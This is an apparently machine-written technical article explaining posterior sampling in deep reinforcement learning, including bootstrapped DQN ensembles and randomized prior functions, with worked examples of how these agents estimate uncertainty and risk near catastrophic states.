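# Approximate posterior sampling in deep reinforcement learning and its uncertainty near dangerous states

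## Posterior sampling and why deep agents need a stand-in for it

Posterior sampling is a rule for choosing actions under uncertainty. The agent assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about how its world works, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. It then updates the probabilities with new observations and draws again. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, so it is often called Thompson sampling. In 2000, Malcolm Strens applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

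Posterior sampling explores well because it keeps trying whatever might still be best, including some choices that might be disastrous. How often the agent tries those choices depends on which hypotheses it holds and the probability it assigns to each, and an agent built on neural networks has only a rough substitute for both.

### The learning problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for rewards and transitions. At each step the agent sees its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. In many problems the steps are grouped into episodes, such as games of chess, and each episode begins from a starting state. A policy is a rule for which action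 to take in each state.

The Q-function gives, for each state and action, the total future reward of taking that action there and acting well afterwards. An agent with the correct Q-function has no need to plan, since it can simply take the action with the highest value. The function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

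Learning algorithms turn this equation into a training signal. Suppose an action gave a reward of 0.2, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3, and γ is 0.9. The right-hand side, called the Bellman target, is then 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. If the current estimate is 2.5, the algorithm moves it some way towards 2.9. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network supplies the estimates. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes two techniques that keep its training stable. The agent trains on random draws from a replay buffer of past transitions, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. The target is still partly an estimate, because the 3 in the example came from the network and was not observed.

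A plain DQN outputs one number per action and no indication of how reliable that number is. A Bayesian agent keeps track of reliability by assigning a probability to each hypothesis, starting with a prior set before any data arrive. Suppose a lever pays either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. The lever pays once. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of a payout under that hypothesis (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) and rescales the results to sum to one. The agent now believes with 80% probability that the lever pays 80% of the time. These revised probabilities are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next pull.

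### Posterior sampling step by step

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, the hypotheses are whole Markov decision processes. One episode goes like this:

1. The agent draws one complete process, with all its reward and transition rules, from the current posterior.
2. It solves that process: it computes the policy that would be optimal if the drawn process were the real world.
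3. It follows this policy until the episode ends, without redrawing.
4. It updates the posterior on everything it saw and discards the sample.

When there are few states, all of this takes little computation. The posterior over transitions can be a table of counts, and step 4 adds to the counts. The procedure gives no bonus for novelty. If the agent's beliefs give a policy a 30% chance of being the best, the agent uses it in 30% of episodes, and that share falls toward zero as evidence against the policy builds up.

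*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband et al., 2013) gave the method one of its first guarantees, a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent gives up compared with one that knew the truth from the start. If the prior is right, the real world and the sampled world have the same distribution given the data so far. The agent can examine the sampled world completely, so the analysis can use it in place of the unknown real one. Over T steps, expected regret grows no faster than roughly τS√(AT), where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Because this bound grows more slowly than T, regret per step shrinks towards zero.

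The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every episode starts afresh, so it fits catastrophes poorly. A very large loss can be rescaled to fit the unit interval, but the regret bound in the original units then grows by the same factor. And because every episode starts afresh, the setting cannot represent a loss that permanently stops the agent from operating.

PSRL also falls short of the ideal Bayesian agent, which would plan over its own future beliefs and account for what each action might teach it. That ideal is intractable in practice. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, point out that even for a simple finite process, the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with episode length. PSRL avoids this problem by keeping its beliefs fixed until the episode ends.

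### Why the agent commits for a whole episode

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the point with a diver who starts at the top left of an N by N grid. At each step the diver sinks one row and moves left or right. The bottom right corner has a chest that holds, with equal probability, treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and the diver reaches the chest only by moving right at every step.

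A diver who moves at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N per episode, or about once in 10^15 episodes for N = 50. A diver who maximizes expected reward on current beliefs never goes, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip carries a penalty. In about half the episodes, a diver using posterior sampling draws a sample in which the chest holds treasure, and then heads right all the way. This diver learns the best policy in at most about 2N episodes on average, including the time needed to discover which of two buttons means "right" in each cell. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for taking actions that bring neither reward nor information now, because they lead to a place where there is something to learn.

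Redrawing the hypothesis at every step would make posterior sampling explore very inefficiently. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a chain of states where the agent starts in the middle, N steps from either end, and only one end has a reward. An agent that draws once per episode walks straight to one end and knows which end has the reward after a single episode. An agent that redraws at every step moves back and forth, and needs on the order of 2^N episodes to first reach the reward.

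The diver learns what is in the chest by opening it. A penalty of 1 for finding a bomb is acceptable in exchange for that information, but the procedure would be the same if the penalty were larger.

### Sampling a Q-function instead of a model

PSRL breaks down at scale in steps 1 and 2. Representing uncertainty about the transitions of a high-dimensional world is an open problem, and solving the sampled world is a hard planning task. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes PSRL in a way that suggests an alternative. Drawing a process and computing its Q-function amounts to drawing a random Q-function, and the agent acts only through that function. An algorithm that could draw plausible Q-functions directly would need neither the model nor the planning.

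Randomized value functions are a stand-in for posterior sampling. In Osband and colleagues' 2017 version, the agent fits its Q-function to randomly perturbed copies of its data, so each fit gives a somewhat different but plausible function. It then acts greedily on one of them for an episode. Osband and colleagues prove a regret bound similar to PSRL's for small finite environments. The proof does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

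Arumugam and Griffiths observe that most deep-learning work on posterior sampling has taken this route. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an exception, with a scalable method that still samples a model. Arumugam and Griffiths also kept the model, but divided the steps of PSRL among three language models. One maintains a written summary of what is known and unknown, another writes a plausible hypothesis, and the third acts on it. Their agent explored well in small tasks such as the word game Wordle, but performed worse in larger worlds with random transitions.

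### Two kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty discussed so far is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no amount of data removes. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has landed heads n times and tails n times. As n grows, the agent's posterior over the probability of heads narrows around one half. Starting from a uniform prior, its standard deviation is about 0.10 after 10 heads and 10 tails, and about 0.01 after 1,000 of each. The predicted distribution of the next flip stays at half heads and half tails for every n.

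The distinction matters because a popular family of methods, "distributional" reinforcement learning, has a misleading name. These methods replace the single value of an action with a distribution over returns, the total rewards that the agent might collect. That distribution corresponds to the flips of the coin, so it is not the one posterior sampling needs.

Osband and colleagues show what goes wrong when an agent samples from the return distributions instead of the posterior. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always gives 0.9, and the agent knows this. Posterior sampling always chooses the second action, because the agent has no uncertainty left about the average rewards. An agent that samples from the return distributions draws a 1 for the first action half the time and chooses it, so it loses 0.2 per step on average and never improves. Using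 the posterior in place of the return distributions is also harmful when an agent cares about risk, because the agent needs to know how widely outcomes vary, and a posterior over average values does not contain that information.

### The two doors

A small example shows what posterior sampling does when one hypothesis predicts catastrophe, meaning a very large loss that cannot be undone. In every episode the agent opens one of two doors. The familiar door gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never opened the other door and holds two hypotheses about it.

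| | Hypothesis A (95%) | Hypothesis B (5%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unopened door | 1 | −100 | −4.05 |

Hypothesis B is a catastrophic hypothesis, meaning it describes a world in which some available action leads to catastrophe. Assume the agent's posterior probabilities are exactly right.

An agent that maximizes expected reward in the current episode compares 0.5 with −4.05 and leaves the unfamiliar door shut. Exact posterior sampling instead draws one hypothesis per episode and acts as if it were true. With probability 0.95 it draws A, under which the unfamiliar door gives the higher reward of 1, so it opens that door. With probability 0.05 it draws B and takes the familiar door. This gives it no information about the unfamiliar door, so the odds are the same in the next episode. The probability that it has still not opened the unfamiliar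 door after two episodes is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

The agent would still open the door with probability 0.95 if the payoff were −1,000,000 instead of −100, because its choice depends only on which door is better under the sampled hypothesis, not on how much better it is.

Posterior sampling is reasonable if the agent can carry on after the loss and will live through many episodes. Opening the door once, then keeping to whichever door is better, has the higher expected total when at least eleven episodes remain. Over an unlimited run, the expected regret of posterior sampling is only about 5.05, nearly all of it from the 5% chance of a single disaster, whereas an agent that never opens the door gives up 0.475 per episode. The regret guarantee therefore holds here despite the possible catastrophe. But whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 10,000,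 it takes more than a thousand episodes to be worthwhile, yet posterior sampling still opens the door in the first or second. If no later reward can make up for the loss, the number of episodes doesn't matter.

Posterior sampling also does not seek safer ways to learn. Suppose the agent can spend an episode looking through a keyhole, for a reward of 0.4, and learn for certain what is behind the unfamiliar door. Even with only two episodes left, looking first is the best plan, with an expected total of 1.375 against 1 for taking the familiar door twice. Posterior sampling never looks, because looking is not the best action under either hypothesis. The best action is to open the unfamiliar door under A and to take the familiar one under B. Russo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which Thompson sampling never plays an action that would reveal everything at once, because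 that action cannot earn the top reward.

Suppose instead that the agent knew for certain that each opening of the second door gives a reward of 1 with 95% probability and −100 with 5% probability. For a single opening, the odds are the same as before. But the door's expected reward is now −4.05 under every hypothesis the agent holds, so posterior sampling never opens it, even though it accepts the same odds when they come from the agent's uncertainty about the door.

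An agent can therefore have a faithful posterior and still not use it cautiously. The tutorial by Russo and colleagues describes one cautious rule that allows only actions whose expected reward exceeds a fixed floor. With a floor of 0, an agent with the same beliefs would not open the second door. If hypothesis A were true, the agent would still never open that door unless it could learn something about it from similar doors.

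### Why nobody can compute the exact posterior

With two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is a line of arithmetic. In a deep agent the hypotheses are settings of a neural network's weights, written θ, and for data D the rule reads:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

A computer can easily calculate the numerator for any one setting of the weights, using how well the network fits the data and how probable the setting was beforehand. The rescaling term, p(D), is much harder to calculate because it adds up the numerator over every possible setting of all the weights. For the lever, it was a sum of two numbers. For a network with a million weights, trying only ten values for each would take 10^1,000,000 evaluations. For continuous weights, the sum is an integral, which has an exact formula when the model's output is linear in its weights and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Neural networks are not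 linear in their weights, and no such formula exists for them.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from the posterior without computing p(D). They move step by step through the space of weights and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, using only the numerator. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods are far more practical than their reputation suggests. They cite successful runs on image networks of 11 to 73 million weights, where sampling took about as long as ordinary training. They also grant that nobody can guarantee, on a realistic computing budget, that the chain has run long enough, so the samples are still approximate. Making a prediction with the samples can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network.

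Those results mostly come from fixed datasets with correct answers attached, and a reinforcement learning agent has neither. Its data grow with every episode, so its posterior keeps going out of date. Its training targets also contain its own estimates, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that methods which learn a Q-function from such targets infer a posterior over the Bellman operator, the map from a current Q-function to its updated targets, rather than over Q-functions. An agent could do that inference perfectly and still lack the distribution that posterior sampling requires.

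Deep agents therefore use methods that need less computation to produce many different Q-functions from the same experience. Some train an ensemble of networks, each on a different resampling of the data. Others add a fixed random function to each network in an ensemble. Dropout uses a single network and switches off random units inside it.

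## Bootstrapped ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, that learn the same task from different data or different initial weights. The members should agree where the agent has enough experience to determine the answer, and they can differ elsewhere. A deep agent can use their disagreement as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. It can also imitate posterior sampling by picking one member at random and acting as if that member's Q-function were correct. The usual way to give the members different data is the bootstrap, a statistical method older than deep learning.

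### The statistical bootstrap

Bradley Efron's bootstrap, from 1979, is a way to measure how far an estimate might be from the truth using only one dataset. Ideally, a statistician would collect many more datasets of the same size and see how much the estimate varies. With the bootstrap, the statistician instead draws N observations at random, with replacement, from the N available, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The statistician computes the estimate on many such resamples and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty.

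Suppose five pulls of a lever gave rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.6. One resample might be 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, with an average of 0.8, and another 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, with an average of 0.4. Over many resamples, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is a fair estimate of how uncertain the lever's average reward is after five pulls. A variant called the Bayesian bootstrap keeps every observation but gives each a random weight.

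Bootstrapped estimates resemble draws from a posterior, and sometimes they are exact draws. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) considers levers that give a reward of either 0 or 1. Applying the Bayesian bootstrap to the real pulls plus a few invented ones gives exact posterior draws, with the invented pulls acting as the prior. For instance, adding one invented 1 and one invented 0 for a lever is equivalent to assuming beforehand that all its possible reward rates are equally likely. This equivalence does not hold for neural networks, but the same procedure can still be applied by training K networks on K resamples of the data.

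### Bootstrapped DQN

In 2016 Osband and colleagues built this recipe into a deep Q-network and called the result bootstrapped DQN. The agent keeps K Q-functions, either as K separate networks or as K output "heads" on one network, and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an episode it picks one member at random, with equal probabilities.
2. It follows that member until the episode ends, always taking the action to which the member assigns the highest value.
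3. It stores every transition in a replay buffer that all members use. With each transition it stores a mask, a list of K random numbers that set how much weight each member gives that transition in training.
4. In training, each member moves its estimates towards its own Bellman targets, which it computes from an older copy of itself.

The distribution of the masks determines the type of bootstrap. A fair coin flip for each member gives the "double-or-nothing" bootstrap. Poisson counts with mean 1 approximate resampling with replacement, and exponentially distributed weights match the Bayesian bootstrap. If every mask value is 1, all members train on all the data and the method is an ordinary ensemble. In the 2016 experiments, a single coin flip with probability p determined whether a member received the data from a whole episode.

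Step 4 passes uncertainty about a state back to the states that lead to it. In the earlier Bellman example, a member that values the next state at 3 trains towards 2.9, and a member that values it at 1 trains towards 1.1. Their estimates for the earlier state therefore differ too, even though both trained on the same transition. Over many updates, a member's high estimate for a distant state raises its estimate for the starting state, and an agent following that member heads towards the distant state.

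Low estimates propagate to earlier states less easily than high ones because the target uses the value of the best next action. A prediction of disaster reaches earlier states only if the member predicts disaster for every action available in the next state. Otherwise, the target takes its value from another action. This is correct for an agent that will choose well in that state, but it means that a member can predict a catastrophe one step ahead and still assign high values to the actions that lead towards it.

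### The 2016 experiments

The first tests used chains of N states. The agent started near the left end and had N + 9 steps per episode, and the best policy was to go right at every step. An agent that explores through occasional random actions needs at least about 2^(N−11) episodes, which is over a million for a chain of 31 states. Osband and colleagues gave each algorithm 2,000 episodes, and only bootstrapped DQN kept learning as the chains grew longer. Two variants with the same architecture failed. One redrew the member at every step and the other followed the members' majority vote, so neither committed to one member for a whole episode.

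The ensemble can explore further if some member happens to value the untried action more highly than the familiar one at the edge of the explored part. No member needs to begin with the entire route, which would be exponentially unlikely. Osband and colleagues also tried a noisier chain, where moving right worked only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN did about as well as PSRL there, although only PSRL was given a table of the true states.

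Bootstrapped DQN was trained on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with ten ensemble members as heads on one shared trunk. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, and its peak scores were roughly similar. On a measure of reward accumulated over the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games, it scored 0.62 against 0.29 for DQN. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it found the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from finding it. DQN found no reward in that game in 200 million frames.

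Two details of the Atari set-up would matter in a dangerous environment. After the first million steps, the agent still took a random action about 1% of the time, whatever its members predicted, so it was not a pure posterior sampler. Osband and colleagues also clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 to stabilize training. The risky door described earlier gives 1 with 95% probability and −100 with 5%. Clipping turns the loss of 100 into a loss of 1, which raises the door's average reward from −4.05 to 0.9. This is higher than the familiar door's 0.5, so an agent that learned the clipped values perfectly would open the risky door every time.

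### Where the disagreement comes from

On Atari, Osband and colleagues found similar performance for every value of p they tried, so the masks meant to make the ensemble members differ had little effect. They chose p = 1 because lower values require more training passes. At p = 1 there is no bootstrap, since every member trains on the same data, and the only prior came from the random initial weights drawn separately for each member.

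Osband and colleagues called the result surprising and offered several explanations. Each member has its own targets, so small initial differences can grow during training. Deep networks that start from different weights may also generalize differently even where they agree on the data. Atari games are deterministic, so each recorded transition shows the only possible outcome, and a member gains little from seeing a different subset. Replay memories would probably fill up with nearly identical data in any case. They did not claim that random initialization would be enough in general, and resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty on a simple regression problem in the same paper.

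Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, found in theory and experiment that bootstrapping helps when the ratio of signal to noise varies between inputs. An emulator without noise has no such variation. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that masks giving each member only about three quarters of the data lowered scores in the Atari games they tested. The bootstrapped DQN baseline for Atari in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has ten members, a shared trunk and no masks. It stopped improving earlier than the other agents on Qbert and Gravitar.

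Random initialization is a weak prior because training changes the same weights that make the ensemble members differ at the start. In 2018, Osband and colleagues tested twenty-member bootstrapped agents on a grid like the diver's. The version without an explicit prior beat random exploration but fell behind as the problem grew. On a task that gave a reward only once the agent had swung up and balanced a pole, the same version never earned a positive score. Agents whose members also had fixed random functions added to their outputs solved both tasks.

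### What diversity costs

Sharing a trunk between heads saves a lot of computation. Ten heads added less than 20% to the running time of DQN, far less than ten separate networks would add. Osband and colleagues note that sharing also leads to "lower diversity between heads".

The heads receive only the features that the trunk computes from each input. If the trunk computes the same features for a dry road and an icy one, each head assigns the same values to both. The heads' disagreement will therefore be the same for both roads, regardless of the number of heads or the bootstrap masks. This could happen when a dangerous state resembles a safe one, because training does little to make the trunk learn a distinction that has never affected a reward.

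*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a related design, in which five heads on one trunk predict how a four-legged robot will move. Even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied in every ensemble tested. The released program made this mismatch worse by feeding all five members their average prediction at each step. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, against 68% for a calibrated model. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Bootstrapped DQN's separate targets serve a similar purpose, because they let each member build on its own earlier estimates. The disagreement ranked the errors well, so it was somewhat useful for finding the worst predictions. The measurements cover one robot and one gait, and Singh did not train a policy on the model.

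Using separate networks to make the members as different as possible can also make each member perform worse. Lin and colleagues trained ten separate networks with a common replay buffer on 55 Atari games and compared individual members with a single agent trained on the same amount of data. In most games the individual members did worse. A majority vote at test time recovered much of the loss, and in most of the games where the ensemble beat the single agent, its members individually did worse than that agent. Much of the benefit credited to better exploration therefore came from voting.

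Lin and colleagues traced the problem to members learning mostly from data that other members generated. In an ensemble of ten, each member generates only a tenth of its own training data. To isolate the effect, they trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent acting in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The agent that seldom acted learned much less from the same data, and the gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member. An agent that mostly acts for itself will try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates, which a passive agent seldom gets to do.

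Sharing layers or using fewer members improved the individual members but made their votes less varied, which reduced the gain from voting. Lin and colleagues' remedy keeps the networks separate and has each one learn the others' Q-functions as a side task. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for ensembles of policies running in very large numbers of parallel simulations. Limiting how far the policies could diverge improved both learning speed and final performance.

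These results are a problem for an agent that represents its uncertainty through disagreement among ensemble members. Making the members more alike often raises scores on ordinary tasks, but the scores don't show whether the agent has lost uncertainty it would need elsewhere.

### Outcomes that resampling cannot produce

A resample contains only observations from the original data, which can make an agent stop exploring too early. Osband and Van Roy gave an example with two levers. One always pays 0.01, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so its average payoff is twice as high. The agent tries each lever once and, with 98% probability, sees 0.01 and 0. Every resample of a single observation is that same observation, so every bootstrap estimate ranks the first lever higher and the agent never tries the second again. Switching between types of bootstrap made little difference.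 Adding artificial observations, which act as a prior, fixed the problem.

In 2018 Osband and colleagues argued more generally that if an agent has only ever seen zero reward, resampling its data will never produce a positive one. They illustrated this by fitting small networks to eleven points, ten at zero and the rightmost at 5. A plain ensemble, without resampling, fitted the data and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble was uncertain to the right, because some members' resamples left out the high point, and almost certain to the left, where every resample held only zeros.

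The same reasoning applies to losses. The average of a resample cannot be lower than the lowest observation in the data, and if an agent has never experienced a catastrophe, none of its resamples contain one. When losses are rare, this makes the agent too bold, rather than too timid as in the lever example.

An agent that opens the risky door twenty times has a 36% chance of seeing no loss. In that case, every resample contains only rewards of 1, so every ensemble member values the door at 1 and the agent keeps opening it. Now suppose a Bayesian agent knows that a loss of 100 is possible and starts out treating every probability of loss as equally likely. After twenty safe openings, it estimates the chance of a loss at 1 in 22 and the door's average reward at −3.6. Under posterior sampling, it would open the door only when it drew a loss probability below about 1 in 200, which happens in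 roughly 10% of episodes.

Neural networks complicate this a little because they also produce values for states they were not trained on. An ensemble member may predict a very low value for an unvisited state because of its initial weights. Such a prediction would not be based on evidence of danger, and training on nearby safe data can erase it.

### After a single catastrophe

Now suppose the agent opens the door a twenty-first time and loses 100. The mask determines which members train on this outcome. Under double-or-nothing masks, each member misses it with probability 1/2. When a member resamples N observations with replacement, each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 0.36 for the 21 openings and about 0.37 for any large dataset. With p = 1, no member misses it.

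The table compares these choices with exact posterior sampling by the Bayesian agent described above. The ensemble results hold if each member learns the exact average of the outcomes it trains on. The spread is the standard deviation of the door's value across the ensemble members, or under the posterior for the Bayesian agent.

| | Episodes in which the agent opens the door, before the loss | Spread before the loss | Episodes in which the agent opens the door, after the loss | Spread after the loss |
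|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior sampling | 10% | 4.4 | 0.5% | 5.8 |
| Double-or-nothing masks | 100% | 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Resampling with replacement | 100% | 0 | 36% | 4.7 |
| All data to every member (p = 1) | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Before the loss, the members of each ensemble agree completely, while the exact posterior is already wide. After it, the masked ensembles have roughly the right spread but act far more recklessly than exact posterior sampling. Their disagreement comes largely from members that never trained on the loss and still value the door at 1. With p = 1 the agent stops opening the door, which is the right decision here, but its members agree completely both before and after the loss, so an observer watching only for disagreement would notice nothing. Whether this agent appears uncertain about a proven danger therefore depends on p, which Osband and colleagues set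 to save computation in games where it hardly affected the score.

The masked ensemble's problem is partly that it acts on the estimates of one randomly chosen member. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists several later methods that use the lowest estimate among the members instead. With ten members and double-or-nothing masks, the chance that all ten miss a loss observed once is 1 in 1,024, so the lowest estimate would almost always reflect it. Taking the minimum still doesn't protect against a loss that has never been observed.

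If the door causes a disaster every time and the agent can start again afterwards, the masked agent learns by repetition. The member whose choice caused the disaster has an even chance of not training on it. Members that missed it will open the door again when their turn comes, and each new disaster is masked at random again. With ten members, it takes 4.7 disasters on average before every member has trained on at least one, compared with one disaster under p = 1. When masks cover whole episodes, as they did in 2016, a member that misses the disaster also misses the steps that led up to it, including any warning signs.

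Even if the replay buffer stores a loss, the loss may not have a lasting effect on the agent. The Atari agent kept its latest million transitions and, every four steps, trained on 32 of them drawn at random. It therefore drew each transition about eight times on average before discarding it. A catastrophe that happened once would account for about eight of the eight million draws made over that period.

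## Randomized prior functions and other explicit priors

An ensemble trained only on its own experience cannot predict an outcome missing from that experience. In the lever example, a few invented observations solved this problem by acting as a prior, but inventing observations is harder in an environment with millions of states. In 2018, Osband and colleagues instead gave each ensemble member a randomized prior function, a random function that stays fixed during training.

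### A fixed network beside each trained one

Each member estimates values as a sum:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Here f_k is the trainable network of member k, p_k is its prior function, a second network whose random weights never change, and the prior scale β sets how large the prior's outputs are. Training adjusts f_k to reduce the error of the sum f_k + βp_k. Suppose βp_k is 7 for some action, and the data show that the action is worth 0. Then f_k learns to output −7. Another member, whose scaled prior is −12, learns to output 12, so both members predict 0. In a state unlike any in the data, f_k has not learned to cancel the prior, so the members still disagree.

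The rest of the agent is bootstrapped DQN with double-or-nothing masks. Each member includes its own prior function in its Bellman targets, so a high value for an unvisited state raises the member's estimates for the states that lead there.

Osband and colleagues also tried using the random initial weights as the prior, by penalizing each ensemble member for moving away from them. The penalty had little or no benefit. They suggest that a network has so many weights that a penalty on them barely constrains its few outputs, whereas a prior function acts on the outputs directly.

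### Where the method is exact

Lemma 3 of the 2018 paper concerns a model that is linear in its weights. Each observation y equals θ·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², where x is a list of input numbers and θ a list of unknown weights. The prior for each weight is Gaussian with variance λ. The following procedure then produces one exact sample from the posterior:

1. Draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior.
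2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every observed y.
3. Find the correction θ that minimizes the squared error of θ̃ + θ on the noisy data, plus a penalty of σ²/λ times the sum of the squared corrections.
4. Keep θ̃ + θ.

The best correction in step 3 is a linear function of the prior draw and the noisy data, both of which are Gaussian, so the result is Gaussian. Its mean and covariance match those of the posterior, and these determine a Gaussian distribution, so the result is a sample from the posterior. Running the procedure K times gives K independent samples.

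Dwaracherla and colleagues extend this result to noise that varies between inputs by giving noisier observations less weight. They also prove that linear members with neither a prior draw nor added noise all reach the same weights, so an ensemble of any size would show no disagreement.

The proof fails for neural networks because their outputs are not linear in their weights. As a result, the best correction is not a linear function of the Gaussian draws, and the true posterior is not Gaussian. Training may also miss the best correction, since it can settle on any of many solutions. Osband and colleagues offer the lemma as a sanity check that several rival methods fail, and rely on experiments for deep networks.

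Extremely wide networks come closer to the linear case, because training changes each weight so little that the output is almost linear in the changes. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) studies the limit of infinite width. Even in that limit, an ordinary ensemble does not sample from a posterior, because its random starting functions lack some of the variation needed when all the layers are trained. He and colleagues add the missing variation with a fixed random function and prove that each trained member is then an exact posterior sample. Their proof assumes a fixed dataset and infinite width, whereas the agents in the main 2018 experiment had 20 hidden units and training targets that kept changing.

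### A worked example

Suppose the input is one-hot, meaning a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current state and action. Each state-action pair then has its own weight, which is its estimated value, and data about one pair gives no information about another. If the noise variance is 1 and the prior standard deviation is 10, then λ is 100, and after n visits to a pair the posterior variance of its value is 1/(n + 1/100).

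With no visits, the variance is 100, the same as the prior variance. One visit reduces it to about 0.99, and 100 visits reduce it to about 0.01. The variance of an unvisited pair stays at 100 no matter how many times the agent visits another pair.

The procedure in Lemma 3 gives the same answer. Suppose a member's prior draw is 7, the agent visits once and receives 0, and the added noise turns that 0 into 0.5. The best correction is −6.44, so the member's estimate is 0.56. Across many members, the estimates have a variance of 0.99. With the random priors but no added noise, the variance would be about 0.01, a hundred times too small.

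The deep agent replaces the noise with double-or-nothing masks. After a single visit, about half the members never train on that visit and keep their full prior spread, so the variance across members is about 50 instead of 0.99. The excess shrinks quickly because the share of members that have missed every visit halves with each visit.

### How a symmetric prior produces optimism

Suppose the agent reaches a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. For any one member, the value of each action is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The member would take the better action, so it values the state at the larger of the two draws, which averages 10/√π, or about 5.6. The agent therefore expects a state it has never seen to be worth 5.6, even though the prior is symmetric around 0. The Bellman update then passes this value back to earlier states. Osband and colleagues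 give this as the reason their agent seeks out new states even when it has never received a reward.

The effect grows with the number of actions. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, simulated the largest of several Gaussian draws and found that it averaged 1.03 standard deviations for four draws and 1.54 for ten, which would be 10.3 and 15.4 in this example.

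Trying one action does not remove the optimism. If that action gave a reward of 0, a member still assigns the other action a higher value with probability one half, and the state's average value is still about 4.0.

This optimism follows correctly from the prior. If action values were independent and symmetric about zero, most states would have at least one good action. A member's value for a state is negative only if its draws for all actions are negative. The probability of this is 1 in 4 with two actions and 1 in 262,144 with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. A skid on ice makes every action bad, which would be a rare coincidence under a prior with independent actions.

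### Experiments with prior functions

The main test used the diver's grid, with sizes from N = 5 to N = 60. Unlike in the 2017 version by Osband and colleagues, the chest always held treasure, so one policy out of 2^N earned 0.99 and the rest earned 0 or less. Each agent had 20 members and up to 500,000 episodes.

The learning time of the ensemble with prior functions grew roughly as N³, where N is the grid size, so doubling the grid from 30 to 60 made learning take about eight times as long. For random exploration, the same change would multiply the time by about a billion. Larger ensembles did better, though the gains soon levelled off. An agent that received a bonus for rarely visited states did much worse at every bonus size, even with exact visit counts.

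The grid may make the method look better than it is. Its states are one-hot encoded, so a cell the diver has never reached gives the network a completely different input from every cell in the data. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, note that this makes almost any random prior a useful signal of novelty. They tested an ensemble with randomized priors in three environments without rewards, measuring how much of each it explored. It did well in a spiral maze but gave little benefit in a 50 by 50 diver's grid or with a simulated running robot.

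Osband and colleagues also tested agents on balancing a pole that starts out hanging down from a cart. The agent received a reward only while the pole was upright and nearly still and the cart was near the centre, and it was penalized 0.1 for moving the cart. An agent that never moves therefore earns 0, which is more than most attempts to learn earn. The network received five continuous numbers describing the cart and pole, so it had to generalize between similar states. Every agent except the ensemble with prior functions failed, including D4PG, a strong distributional method.

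Osband and colleagues' last test was Montezuma's Revenge, where the ensemble members shared a trunk. They varied the prior scale and found that the prior function could be critical to successful exploration. A video on their companion site shows a trained agent scoring 3,000 points.

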